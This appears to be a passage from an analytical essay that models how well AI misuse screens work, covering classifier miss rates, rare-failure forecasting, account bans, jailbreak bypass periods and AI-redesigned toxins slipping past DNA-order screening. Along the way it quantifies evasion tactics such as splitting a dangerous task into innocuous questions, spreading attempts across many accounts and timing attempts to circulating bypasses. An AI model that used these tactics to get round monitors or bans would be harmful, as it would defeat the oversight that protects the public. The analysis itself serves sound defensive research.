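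Thieves may also target vetted accounts because of what they unlock, so a theft rate measured on ordinary accounts could be too low for vetted ones. OpenAI has taken three measures that lower $\theta$ directly. It has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, and reduced refusals stay off until an approved user switches them on.

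A hardware key doesn't stop its owner from misusing the model, and trusted people can misuse their access, as the FBI agent and spy Robert Hanssen did. Vetted biologists and security testers are also mostly experts, so the few who turn to misuse are more likely to succeed than the average user. The 24-hour notice rule helps only after a colleague has noticed something.

In 2025 OpenAI judged the risk from trusted access to be minimal, citing strict conditions and its vetting. But in August 2026 it wrote that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage", from misuse or from the models' own behaviour, and argued that helping defenders was worth those risks. Evaluating that argument requires estimating both how well the vetting works and how often malicious users get hold of approved accounts.

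### Press's square-root rule

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) showed that under certain assumptions, checking people in proportion to their risk is no better than choosing them at random. His main example was secondary screening at airports.

Press assumes that there is one malfeasor, or wrongdoer, among $N$ people, and that the authorities know the probability $p_i$ that it is person $i$. On each search they pick person $i$ with probability $q_i$. They keep no record of past searches, so they may pick the same person again. If person $i$ is the malfeasor, finding them takes $1/q_i$ searches on average. The overall average is therefore

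$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Searching in proportion to risk means $q_i = p_i$. Every term is then 1, and the average is $N$. Picking people uniformly means $q_i = 1/N$, and the average is again $N$. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, a blog post about the paper, derives the best choice with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the $q_i$ add up to 1:

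$$-\frac{p_i}{q_i^2} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}$$

Someone who is 100 times as likely to be the malfeasor should therefore face ten times as many searches. Take 10,000 people, of whom 100 are each 100 times as risky as any of the others (own arithmetic):

| Strategy | Average number of searches | Chance of success within 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
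| Uniform at random | 10,000 | 1% |
| In proportion to risk | 10,000 | 20% |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 5,970 | 5% |
| Everyone once, riskiest first | 2,538 | 50% |

When people are searched in proportion to their risk, finding a wrongdoer in the high-risk group of 100 takes 199 searches on average. Finding one among the other 9,900 people takes 19,900, because half the searches go to the same 100 people repeatedly. Searching in proportion to the square root of risk wastes fewer searches on repeats.

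Press's square-root rule minimises the average length of a search that continues until it succeeds, but a developer trying to stop an attack may have a deadline. *The mathematics of profiling* (2012), a blog post that questions how far Press's result applies, suggests maximising the chance of success with a fixed number of searches instead. With only 100 searches, searching in proportion to risk is four times as likely to succeed as the square-root rule (last column of the table).

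The result doesn't directly apply to a classifier that reads every exchange, because it doesn't have to choose whom to check. The result could apply to human reviewers, who can read only a few accounts. But reviewers can keep a list of the accounts they have read, which lets them start with the riskiest and avoid repeats. Press calls this approach the strategy of an authoritarian government and uses it as the standard of efficiency.

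Repeated searches are useful when evidence appears over time. *The mathematics of profiling* points out that a hijacker needs to get equipment onto a plane only once, so each ticket is a separate case, while a smuggler who flies often can be caught on any trip. A biological plot that takes weeks of questions resembles smuggling, so a reviewer who found nothing in an account in March may have reason to look again in April.

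Press also considers searchers who recognise the misuser only with probability $s_i$ at each look. The best $q_i$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{p_i/s_i}$, so people who are harder to recognise get more looks. With recognition rates of 0.98 for novices and 0.30 for experts, an expert would get 1.8 times as many looks as an equally suspicious novice. Press assumes that looks are independent. No number of looks will find a misuser whose disguise always works, because $s_i$ is then zero.

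### Objections to priors based on groups

The rule also needs accurate probabilities for each person, and developers have very little data to estimate them. They might be tempted to use nationality, profession or institution instead, but nearly all the extra scrutiny would then fall on harmless people, even in the group with the highest rate of attempts.

Press presented his result as an argument against profiling. A notice from his university, *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (UT Austin, 2010), reports his view that racial profiling is ethically questionable and catches terrorists no better than uniform random sampling. His efficiency argument depends on searches being scarce, so it gives little support to objections to group-based thresholds in a classifier that checks everyone, and those objections have to rest on fairness.

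Better use of information can reduce the burden on minorities when there are enough past cases to show what predicts risk. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police officers who frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they would have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, especially minorities. This is possible because police find weapons often enough to learn what predicts them. Developers have no comparable record of catastrophic misuse, so their estimates of group risk would be mostly guesswork, and a wrong guess would burden people without making anyone safer.

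It also matters whether the information concerns conduct or identity. ASIS's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009) notes that Press's study did not distinguish behavioural factors from racial or ethnic ones. A user's request for help evading checks on DNA orders is much stronger evidence than the user's nationality, and a developer can act on it without treating two people differently for the same request.

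Even an accurate group prior creates a problem when it is used to set thresholds. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a paper on forensic evidence, explains that the threshold with the best overall consequences depends on how common guilt is in the population. A classifier set this way would have a lower threshold for riskier groups, and so would wrongly flag more of their harmless members. The paper cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who holds that courts must also keep each innocent person's risk of conviction acceptably low. A blocked answer is much less serious than a conviction, so it is easier to justify some difference between groups in the risk of a false alarm. That difference is harder to justify when a false alarm could lead to a ban or a report to the police, and OpenAI says it may notify law enforcement in extreme cases.

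Trusted access avoids some of these objections because people choose to apply and are judged on individual evidence. They still give up some privacy, because they have to share details of their identity and work with a company that also monitors their use. Anyone who prefers not to apply can keep ordinary access, but that choice is less free for a researcher whose work the ordinary safeguards block. People are also still judged partly by group, because independent biologists can't apply for the biology tier and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, however trustworthy they are. OpenAI could reply that an institution can supervise its staff and take away their access, whereas nobody supervises a person working alone.

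## From thousands of tests to billions of queries: forecasting failures too rare to observe

Suppose that once in a million queries, a chatbot gives a dangerous answer and its safety classifier lets it through. A test of 1,000 queries will contain no such failure 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries will contain about 1,000. Deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. By the rule of three, 1,000 test queries without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 1,000, which would still allow 3 million failures in a billion queries.

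Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem *low probability estimation*. They point out that a feasible number of tests will almost always produce no failures, whether the true rate is 1 in 10 billion or far lower. A developer can try to learn more from each test instead of running billions of them.

### How close a query came to failing

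A test usually records one answer per query, either harmful or not. But language models generate text partly at random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test doesn't distinguish a refused query whose elicitation probability is 1 in 100 from one whose probability is 1 in a trillion.

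If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer to $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The probability of at least one failure can be high even when every $p_i$ is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one is 63%. Often, though, a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities account for most of the risk, so the researchers forecast how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises. $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in $n$. A test with 1,000 queries gives rough values for $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$, but it has too few queries to estimate $Q(100{,}000)$ directly.

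Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to extend the data. For many different distributions, the largest of a great many values follows one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score $-\log(-\log p)$. The score of the one-in-$n$ query then rises in a straight line with $\log n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line is a power law with two fitted constants, $C$ and $k$:

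$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the power law shrinks it by another third with each further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
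| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

### The misuse experiment

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten questions about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question, all designed to draw out one piece of dangerous information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the answer and, for each remaining query, computed the probability that the target model would reply with a particular harmful sentence. This takes only one run because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku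 and the base models behind them.

The researchers used results for 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. They compared the extreme-value fit with a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many unremarkable queries determine its shape. The table shows both methods' average logarithmic errors as factors (own arithmetic). A factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

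| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployed queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

For the highest elicitation probability, the extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 47 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 2,500 or more on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of those misses probably concerned sentences too improbable for anyone ever to see. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the extreme-value forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

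The probability of one particular sentence is a poor measure of misuse, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked each answer for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. This result is more encouraging, although an answer that contains the keyword may not help anyone. None of these experiments included a separate safety classifier, but the same method would work with one if a failure were defined as a harmful answer that the classifier doesn't flag.

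### When deployed queries differ from the test

The deployments in the experiment were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to hold at that scale because the extra distance is short on a logarithmic plot. I think this is too optimistic. The straight line they extrapolate describes the kinds of query that dominated the highest scores in the test, and a rarer kind may dominate in larger deployments.

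Suppose one deployed query in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that works half the time. Among 100,000 queries, about ten will use it, and the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. In the invented forecast above, the best query at that scale had only a 1 in 60 chance of success. Even if the developer had drawn its 1,000 test queries from the same traffic, there is about a 90% chance that none would have used the jailbreak, in which case the ten highest scores would have shown no sign of it.

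The method assumes that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not examine what happens when they don't. For example, a jailbreak invented after the test cannot appear in any sample of earlier traffic. The simulated attackers also wrote all their queries without seeing any answers, whereas a real attacker abandons approaches that fail. The researchers suggest building tests from past usage and updating the forecast as traffic arrives. This would help with gradual changes, but a jailbreak that spreads online can change the traffic within a day.

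*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training AI agents so that an extreme-value fit to their results on a few tasks predicts their worst results on many. During training, the researchers randomly split each set of tasks into a small part and a large one, so here too both parts come from the same distribution.

### Fewer samples for each query

The extreme-value fit needs elicitation probabilities as its input, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. The copy gives harmful answers often, and they correct for this by counting each answer according to how much less likely the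 original model was to write it. With $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if an AI judge rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and the copy was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would turn up nothing 95% of the time.

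The estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The copy must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can, in similar enough words. If the copy rarely writes a kind of answer that the original sometimes gives, most runs will miss that kind and their estimates will be too low. Angell and colleagues make this error less likely by blending the copy with the original and letting the original take over after the first words.

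Their measurements also show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they took only the single most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

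Innocently rewording a request can matter even more than repeating it. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat any safeguard, and some versions were thousands of times as likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same question.

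Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and their predictions were good. This was easier than forecasting for a real deployment, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and probably contained other versions of the same questions.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to fairly small models that don't reason before answering. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. When harmful answers are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as they can in flagged traffic. If the judge wrongly calls one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, a true rate of one in a million will look like about 1 in 10,000.

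*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) aims to estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through nine levels, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. At each level, the program discards the cases that fell short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It varies the model's internal activations rather than the text because activations can change in small steps.

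The experiments use a benchmark from Wu and Hilton, in which the rare event is that a tiny model, with one to four layers, picks a particular next word after random input. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The best earlier method that also works on activations tends to overestimate, and the new method was usually less biased. But the earlier method did better when Parulekar and Liu scored the methods in a way that severely penalizes underestimates. For catastrophic misuse, a developer may prefer a method known to overestimate.

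Angell and colleagues' method is closer to practical use because it deals with whole harmful answers from real chatbots. Multilevel splitting can estimate the probability of rarer events, but so far only for single words, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest events. A probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four events in 4.3 billion runs, so its standard error is about 48% of the estimate.

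### What Redwood's classifier let through

An earlier study, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), directly measured the failure rate among outputs that a classifier had accepted. In this study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. After each rejection, the model tried again, up to 100 times.

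With a threshold strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences, the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious ones in a test of 100,033 sentences. LR− was therefore about 0.001, and a pass divided the odds that a sentence was injurious by about 900. A chatbot that blocked a quarter of its harmless answers would have few users, so this result doesn't show what a commercial screen could achieve.

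Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 3.0 in 100,000 accepted sentences were injurious (95% interval 0 to 7.0). After they trained the classifier on attacks that people had written to fool it, the estimate was 2.2 (0 to 5.6), which they do not consider noticeably different. The training clearly helped against attackers, doubling the time that people needed to find a new attack with the researchers' software from 13 to 26 minutes. But 100,000 random tests were too few to detect any change in ordinary use.

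The 3.0 is not simply the share of injurious sentences among those that passed the test, because in use the model generates sentences for each story until one passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier accepts 90% of sentences for a peaceful story and 10% for a violent one, and that 1% of the accepted sentences for violent stories are injurious and none of those for peaceful stories are. If the test contains one sentence for each of many stories, half of them violent, a tenth of the accepted sentences come from violent stories and the failure rate is 0.1%. In use, every story ends up with an accepted sentence, so half of the accepted sentences come from violent stories and the failure rate is 0.5%.

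Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each story by one over its acceptance rate. To estimate that rate, they generated 100 alternative sentences for each test story with a harmless sentence, or nearly 10 million in all (own arithmetic). Only the classifier had to process these, so the step took computing time but no human labour. The weights ran from 1 to 100, so a single missed failure in a heavily weighted story could have raised the estimate a great deal. The researchers warn that this probably makes their intervals too narrow.

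### Repeated tries and account bans

A user who rephrases a question after every block is doing what Redwood's model did, producing new versions until one passes. If a screen misses 2% of dangerous exchanges and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Now suppose the developer closes an account at its third flag. The user fails only if the screen flags all of the first three tries, so the chance of success falls to $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 6% per account.

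The ban helps even more when a plot needs several answers. Without a ban, the chance of getting at least five dangerous answers in 100 tries is about 5%. With a ban at the third flag, the chance of getting five from one account is about 1 in 15 million.

These figures assume that every try has the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead lets the chance differ from one harmful question to the next. It describes the differences with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimates them from a few tries per question. The chance of at least one success in $N$ tries at a random question is then

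$$1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 4.9$ (invented values), the average chance per try is still 2%, but most questions almost never succeed and a few succeed often. The chance of a success in 100 tries is then 27% instead of 87%. With a ban at the third flag it is 5%, close to the earlier 6%. Variation between questions makes long persistence less useful, because tries at a hopeless question are wasted, just as repeated passes add little evidence when some users' disguises always work.

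A ban also stops a person only if opening another account is hard. Ten accounts give the user 30 tries and a 45% chance of success, and 34 accounts bring the chance back to 87%. Collecting five dangerous answers would take an average of 250 tries and about 82 accounts. The ban's value therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new account and on how well the developer recognises returning users. If a user has a 50% chance of returning after each ban, the chance of ever getting a dangerous answer is 11%. It rises to 86% if the chance of returning is 99%.

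Developers can't ban everyone at the third flag, because harmless users get flagged too. Suppose the screen flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's flag rate in live traffic. If these false alarms are independent, an account with 1,000 exchanges has a 1.4% chance of collecting three, and one with 10,000 exchanges has an 88% chance. On a service with 10 million accounts with 1,000 exchanges each, an automatic ban would close about 140,000 accounts by mistake. A human reviewer could prevent most of these mistakes, but review takes time. If a misuser can make 20 more tries before the reviewer acts, that account's chance of success rises from 6% to 37%.

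### Requests in harmless-looking parts

The 2% miss rate applies to exchanges that look dangerous. If a person instead divides a task into questions that each look like ordinary science, the screen will flag each one about as often as it flags a real scientist's question. Suppose a task takes 20 such questions and each has a 5% chance of being flagged. The user then has a 92% chance of finishing with fewer than three flags and so avoiding the ban. Under the same screen and ban, a user who asked openly had only a 6% chance of getting even one answer.

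An attacker who splits a task must know enough to divide it and to put the answers together, which favours experts over novices. Splitting also leaves a trail that a screen of whole accounts could use. If a task is split into 20 questions, each twice as likely to come from a misuser as from a harmless user, and the questions count as independent evidence, together they multiply the odds of misuse by about a million. That would turn a prior of one in a million into roughly even odds.

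But the questions won't be independent, since a vaccine researcher might ask all 20 for one project. A developer would need many account histories to learn how often harmless users ask the whole set. If someone spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, no single screen can check the full set.

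## When attackers learn from the screen: DNA-order screening and chatbot safeguards

A user who splits a dangerous task into ordinary-looking questions raises the miss rate even though the classifier hasn't changed. LR− therefore depends on both the classifier and the requests misusers send it. Unlike a tumour, which doesn't change in response to a scan result, a person who is blocked can try a different request.

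Researchers on *strategic classification* treat this as a game with two moves. In the usual set-up, which *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) follows, a designer commits to a classifier, and the people it judges then alter what they show it. For misuse, suppose that an attacker can choose among several approaches. Approach $a$ costs $c(a)$ in time, money and skill, gets past the screen with probability $m(a)$, and leaves a chance $s(a)$ of carrying out the attack afterwards. An attacker willing to pay up to $B$ does best with the approach that reaches

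$$\max_{a:\ c(a)\,\le\, B}\ m(a)\,s(a)$$

The residual-risk formula should use the screen's miss rate for the best approach an attacker can find in the time they will spend. An attacker who spends ten minutes may find nothing better than a plain question, which the screen misses 1% of the time, while one who spends a month may find an approach that the screen misses 90% of the time.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

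Companies that make DNA to order were screening for misuse long before chatbots existed. A biologist who has designed a protein on a computer usually buys the DNA that encodes it, and the maker checks both the customer and the sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on this screening, explains that a negative result is meant to establish with high confidence that an order is safe. But most tools compare the order with a database of known dangerous sequences, so a negative result rules out only those sequences and their close variants.

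Around October 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of a toxin that the screening software didn't recognise. They then ran a larger test with DNA companies and biosecurity specialists, published in *Science* in October 2025. The test, done entirely on computers, used about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

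The software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions, and that for the toxin ricin the share flagged sometimes fell to zero. Software updates raised average detection to 72%. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives a figure of 97% after the update. The higher figure appears to cover only the designs that computer models rated most likely to work. If false alarms are rare, the rates translate as follows (the last column is own arithmetic):

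| What the order encodes | Share flagged | LR− |
|---|---|---|
| Original proteins | nearly all | near 0 |
| Redesigned proteins, one tool before its update | about 23% | 0.77 |
| Redesigned ricin, worst case before the updates | 0% | 1 |
| Redesigned proteins, average after the updates | 72% | 0.28 |
| Designs most likely to work, after the updates | 97% | 0.03 |

Before the screening updates, passing the screen was strong evidence that a DNA order was not for a natural toxin, but almost no evidence that it was not for a redesigned one.

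About 3% of the designs considered more likely to work still went undetected. Nobody knows whether they would work, because the researchers made none of the proteins. An attacker also wouldn't know which designs belong to the 3% without placing orders, each of which might be flagged. The record of which designs passed is therefore sensitive in itself. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the study, says on a Microsoft Research podcast that having the sequences together with their screening results could make an attacker's life "quite a bit easier" than having the sequences alone. The team sorted its data into three tiers, and her organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who may see them.

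### What an old pass is worth

Suppose a DNA company passed an order in September 2023 and learned of the weakness a month later. The pass now counts for less, because the company has discovered a kind of misuse that its software couldn't detect. How much less depends on the share $x$ of misusers who were already using design tools. If the software missed 2% of ordinary misuse (an invented rate) and 77% of redesigned proteins, then

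$$\text{LR}^- = 0.02\,(1-x) + 0.77\,x$$

The ratio is 0.02 when $x = 0$ and rises to 0.095 when $x$ is 10%. For orders that passed before such tools existed, the ratio is still 0.02, since $x$ was zero then. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. If he is right, nearly all the orders that passed in those years were harmless, regardless of what the software missed.

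A company that has kept its records can run the updated software on old orders. A flag may come too late to stop a delivery, but it still identifies a customer to question. A chatbot developer can likewise rescan stored conversations after fixing a weakness. OpenAI expects that a person would have to probe its model for weeks or months to cause severe biological harm, so a flag that is two weeks late may still come in time.

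Wittmann recalls in the podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That first fix covered ricin, and the team still had to check whether it worked for other proteins. The researchers told DNA companies worldwide in about July 2024, some nine months after the discovery. Until then, any company that had not received the first fix would have put too much trust in orders that passed its screening.

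Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it used were two years old by the time it appeared. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated screening tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two held up without further changes. The third missed too much and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both did better. The result is encouraging, but the researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study, so the test provides little evidence about the designs that had got past most of the tools.

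Wittmann and colleagues expect screening that compares DNA orders with known sequences to work less well as design tools improve. Screening would work better with software that predicts what a protein does even when its sequence is unfamiliar, but they know of no such software that is ready for use.

### A miss rate that changes from week to week

A chatbot's classifier can lose most of its sensitivity the day someone publishes a working jailbreak, and recover it the day the developer issues a patch. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had got past deployed classifiers, though it triggered many flags along the way. The institute recommended that developers look for patterns across many queries.

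Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier misses 1% of misuse in normal times and 90% while a bypass circulates, which is 5% of the time. If attempts arrive evenly over the year, the average miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.0545$$

or about 5.5%. The bypass periods contribute 0.045 of this, or 83%. But attempts may well not arrive evenly. People who hear about a bypass may try it at once, and patient ones may wait for the next. The average depends on the share of attempts that fall in the bypass periods, however short those periods are:

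| Share of attempts made while a bypass circulates | Average miss rate | Share of all misses from those periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 83% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

If half of all attempts fall in bypass weeks, which make up 5% of the time, people make attempts 19 times as often in those weeks as in normal ones. Each attempt is also 90 times as likely to get through, so a pass from a bypass week is about 1,700 times as likely to be misuse as one from a normal week.

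In a week when attackers have a working bypass, a test on stored attacks would still show a 1% miss rate, unless someone had already added that bypass to the test set.

Patching bypasses quickly can lower the average miss rate more than improving the classifier does. If attempts are spread evenly over time, cutting the normal miss rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the average from 5.5% to 4.6%. Halving the time each bypass works lowers it to 3.2%.

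Closing bypasses quickly matters even more if a plot needs access over a long period. One bypass that lasts 18 days gives the same total access as six that last three days each, about 5% of a year. Suppose lifetimes are exponentially distributed with those averages, and a plotter needs a month of uninterrupted access because each question depends on the last laboratory result. A bypass with an average life of 18 days lasts the month with probability $e^{-30/18}$, or 19%. For an average life of three days, the probability is $e^{-30/3}$, about 1 in 22,000. But someone who can get every answer in one afternoon does just as well with a short-lived bypass, and has more chances to find one if there are six a year.

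### Noticing a bypass before it spreads

A bypass works until the developer notices and fixes it. OpenAI looks for jailbreaks on social media, through a bounty programme and in production traffic. In 2025 it cited its ability to respond to publicly discovered jailbreaks as one reason it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If someone keeps a jailbreak private, it won't appear on social media, so OpenAI would have to find it in the traffic.

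The best opportunity comes while the attacker is still working on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each try has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a bypass and that the screen flags half of the failures. If the screen judges every query separately and nobody counts the flags, the attacker can continue until something works, after about 2,000 tries on average. If the developer closes the account after 50 flags, the attacker gets only about 100 tries, and the chance of success falls to

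$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{100} \approx 5\%$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user who sends 2,000 queries should get one flag. A virologist whose queries are wrongly flagged 10% of the time would get 200 for the same number, so someone still has to read the queries before banning anyone. An attacker with 20 accounts would get back to 2,000 tries unless the developer recognises that one person controls them all.

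OpenAI tested this kind of detection by sending two days of its red teamers' traffic for ChatGPT agent through its normal enforcement process. Every active red teamer reached the queue for human review, and staff banned the accounts. If all 16 expert red teamers were active, catching every one is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 17% per person (own arithmetic, at 95% confidence). The testers also had little reason to avoid attention, whereas a real attacker would risk losing the account.

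### Deterrence and poorer answers

Some people who would misuse a chatbot never try, because they expect a refusal, a ban or a visit from the police. This deterrence lowers the risk without producing any flags, and it can make the screen look less effective.

In the earlier invented group, nine novices had a miss rate of 2% and one expert had a miss rate of 70%, so the pooled miss rate was 8.8%. If fear of a ban stops eight of the novices, the expected number of people who get through falls by almost a fifth, from 0.88 to 0.72, but the pooled miss rate quadruples to 36% because only two people try.

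*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) analyzes a similar problem in hiring. Job candidates decide whether to apply partly based on what they know about the screening process, so the choice of classifier changes who applies. A good classifier must be accurate on the applicants, who may differ greatly from the whole population of candidates. Similarly, a chatbot developer needs to know the miss rate among people who still attempt misuse once they know about the safeguards. Red teamers, who have legal protection and can win a bounty, may be quite different from those people.

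Evasion can also reduce the benefit to the attacker. In Anthropic's research, two jailbreaks sharply lowered Claude's score on a science test. Wittmann and colleagues cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may also be unable to change a protein enough to evade the updated software while keeping it functional. In the formula, if an attack without any screen is worth 1 to the attacker, an approach that passes 90% of the time but keeps only a twentieth of the usual chance of success is worth 0.045, while one that passes 10% of the time and loses nothing is worth 0.10. An attacker who knew both figures would choose the second, and the developer would see a much lower miss rate. In practice, attackers may not know how much a disguise has damaged the answer until an experiment fails.

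### When a more precise screen attracts more effort

A more precise classifier can let more unqualified people pass, according to the model in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026). In the model, a screen approves or rejects people who can improve their results through effort, as students do by preparing for an admissions test. Greater precision reduces luck, so fewer people pass without effort and fewer fail after working hard. Effort is then less likely to be wasted, so more unqualified people try. In some conditions, the effect of their added effort outweighs the direct benefit of precision.

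The same mechanism can apply to misuse, as in this example with invented numbers. A noisy classifier passes 20% of plain dangerous requests and 60% of well-disguised ones. A more precise classifier, which measures the same surface features with less error, passes 2% of the plain requests and 90% of the disguised ones. Disguising a request therefore raises its chance of passing by 40 percentage points with the noisy classifier and by 88 with the precise one. If attackers disguise their requests only when the gain is at least 50 points, those facing the noisy classifier ask plainly and get through 20% of the time, while those facing the precise one use the disguise and get through 90% of the time.

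The result depends on what effort can change, so a classifier that became better at recognising the disguise would reduce the 90% and weaken the incentive to exert effort. The model also shows a burden on honest people, since all the qualified applicants exert effort too, like a vaccine researcher who rewrites a question three times to avoid a refusal.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* finds that letting a classifier decline to decide can deter manipulation by making it harder or making it require more resources. A chatbot's classifier could do this by sending doubtful exchanges to a slower monitor or a human reviewer, but that helps only if they are harder to fool than the classifier.

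Adding more screening stages is less reliable when people can change what they present between them. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) shows that applicants who face several classifiers in turn, and adjust to each, can exploit the order to pass them all, even if they seemed unlikely to pass at the start. OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor check the same exchange, so nobody can rewrite it between checks. But a person can describe a harmless project when applying for trusted access and pursue a different one after approval.

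### Misusers who go elsewhere

A block ends the attempt on one service, and the person may continue on another. Write $v$ for the share of blocked misusers who switch to a different model, and $g$ for their chance of success there as a fraction of what it would have been on the first model without a screen. Then

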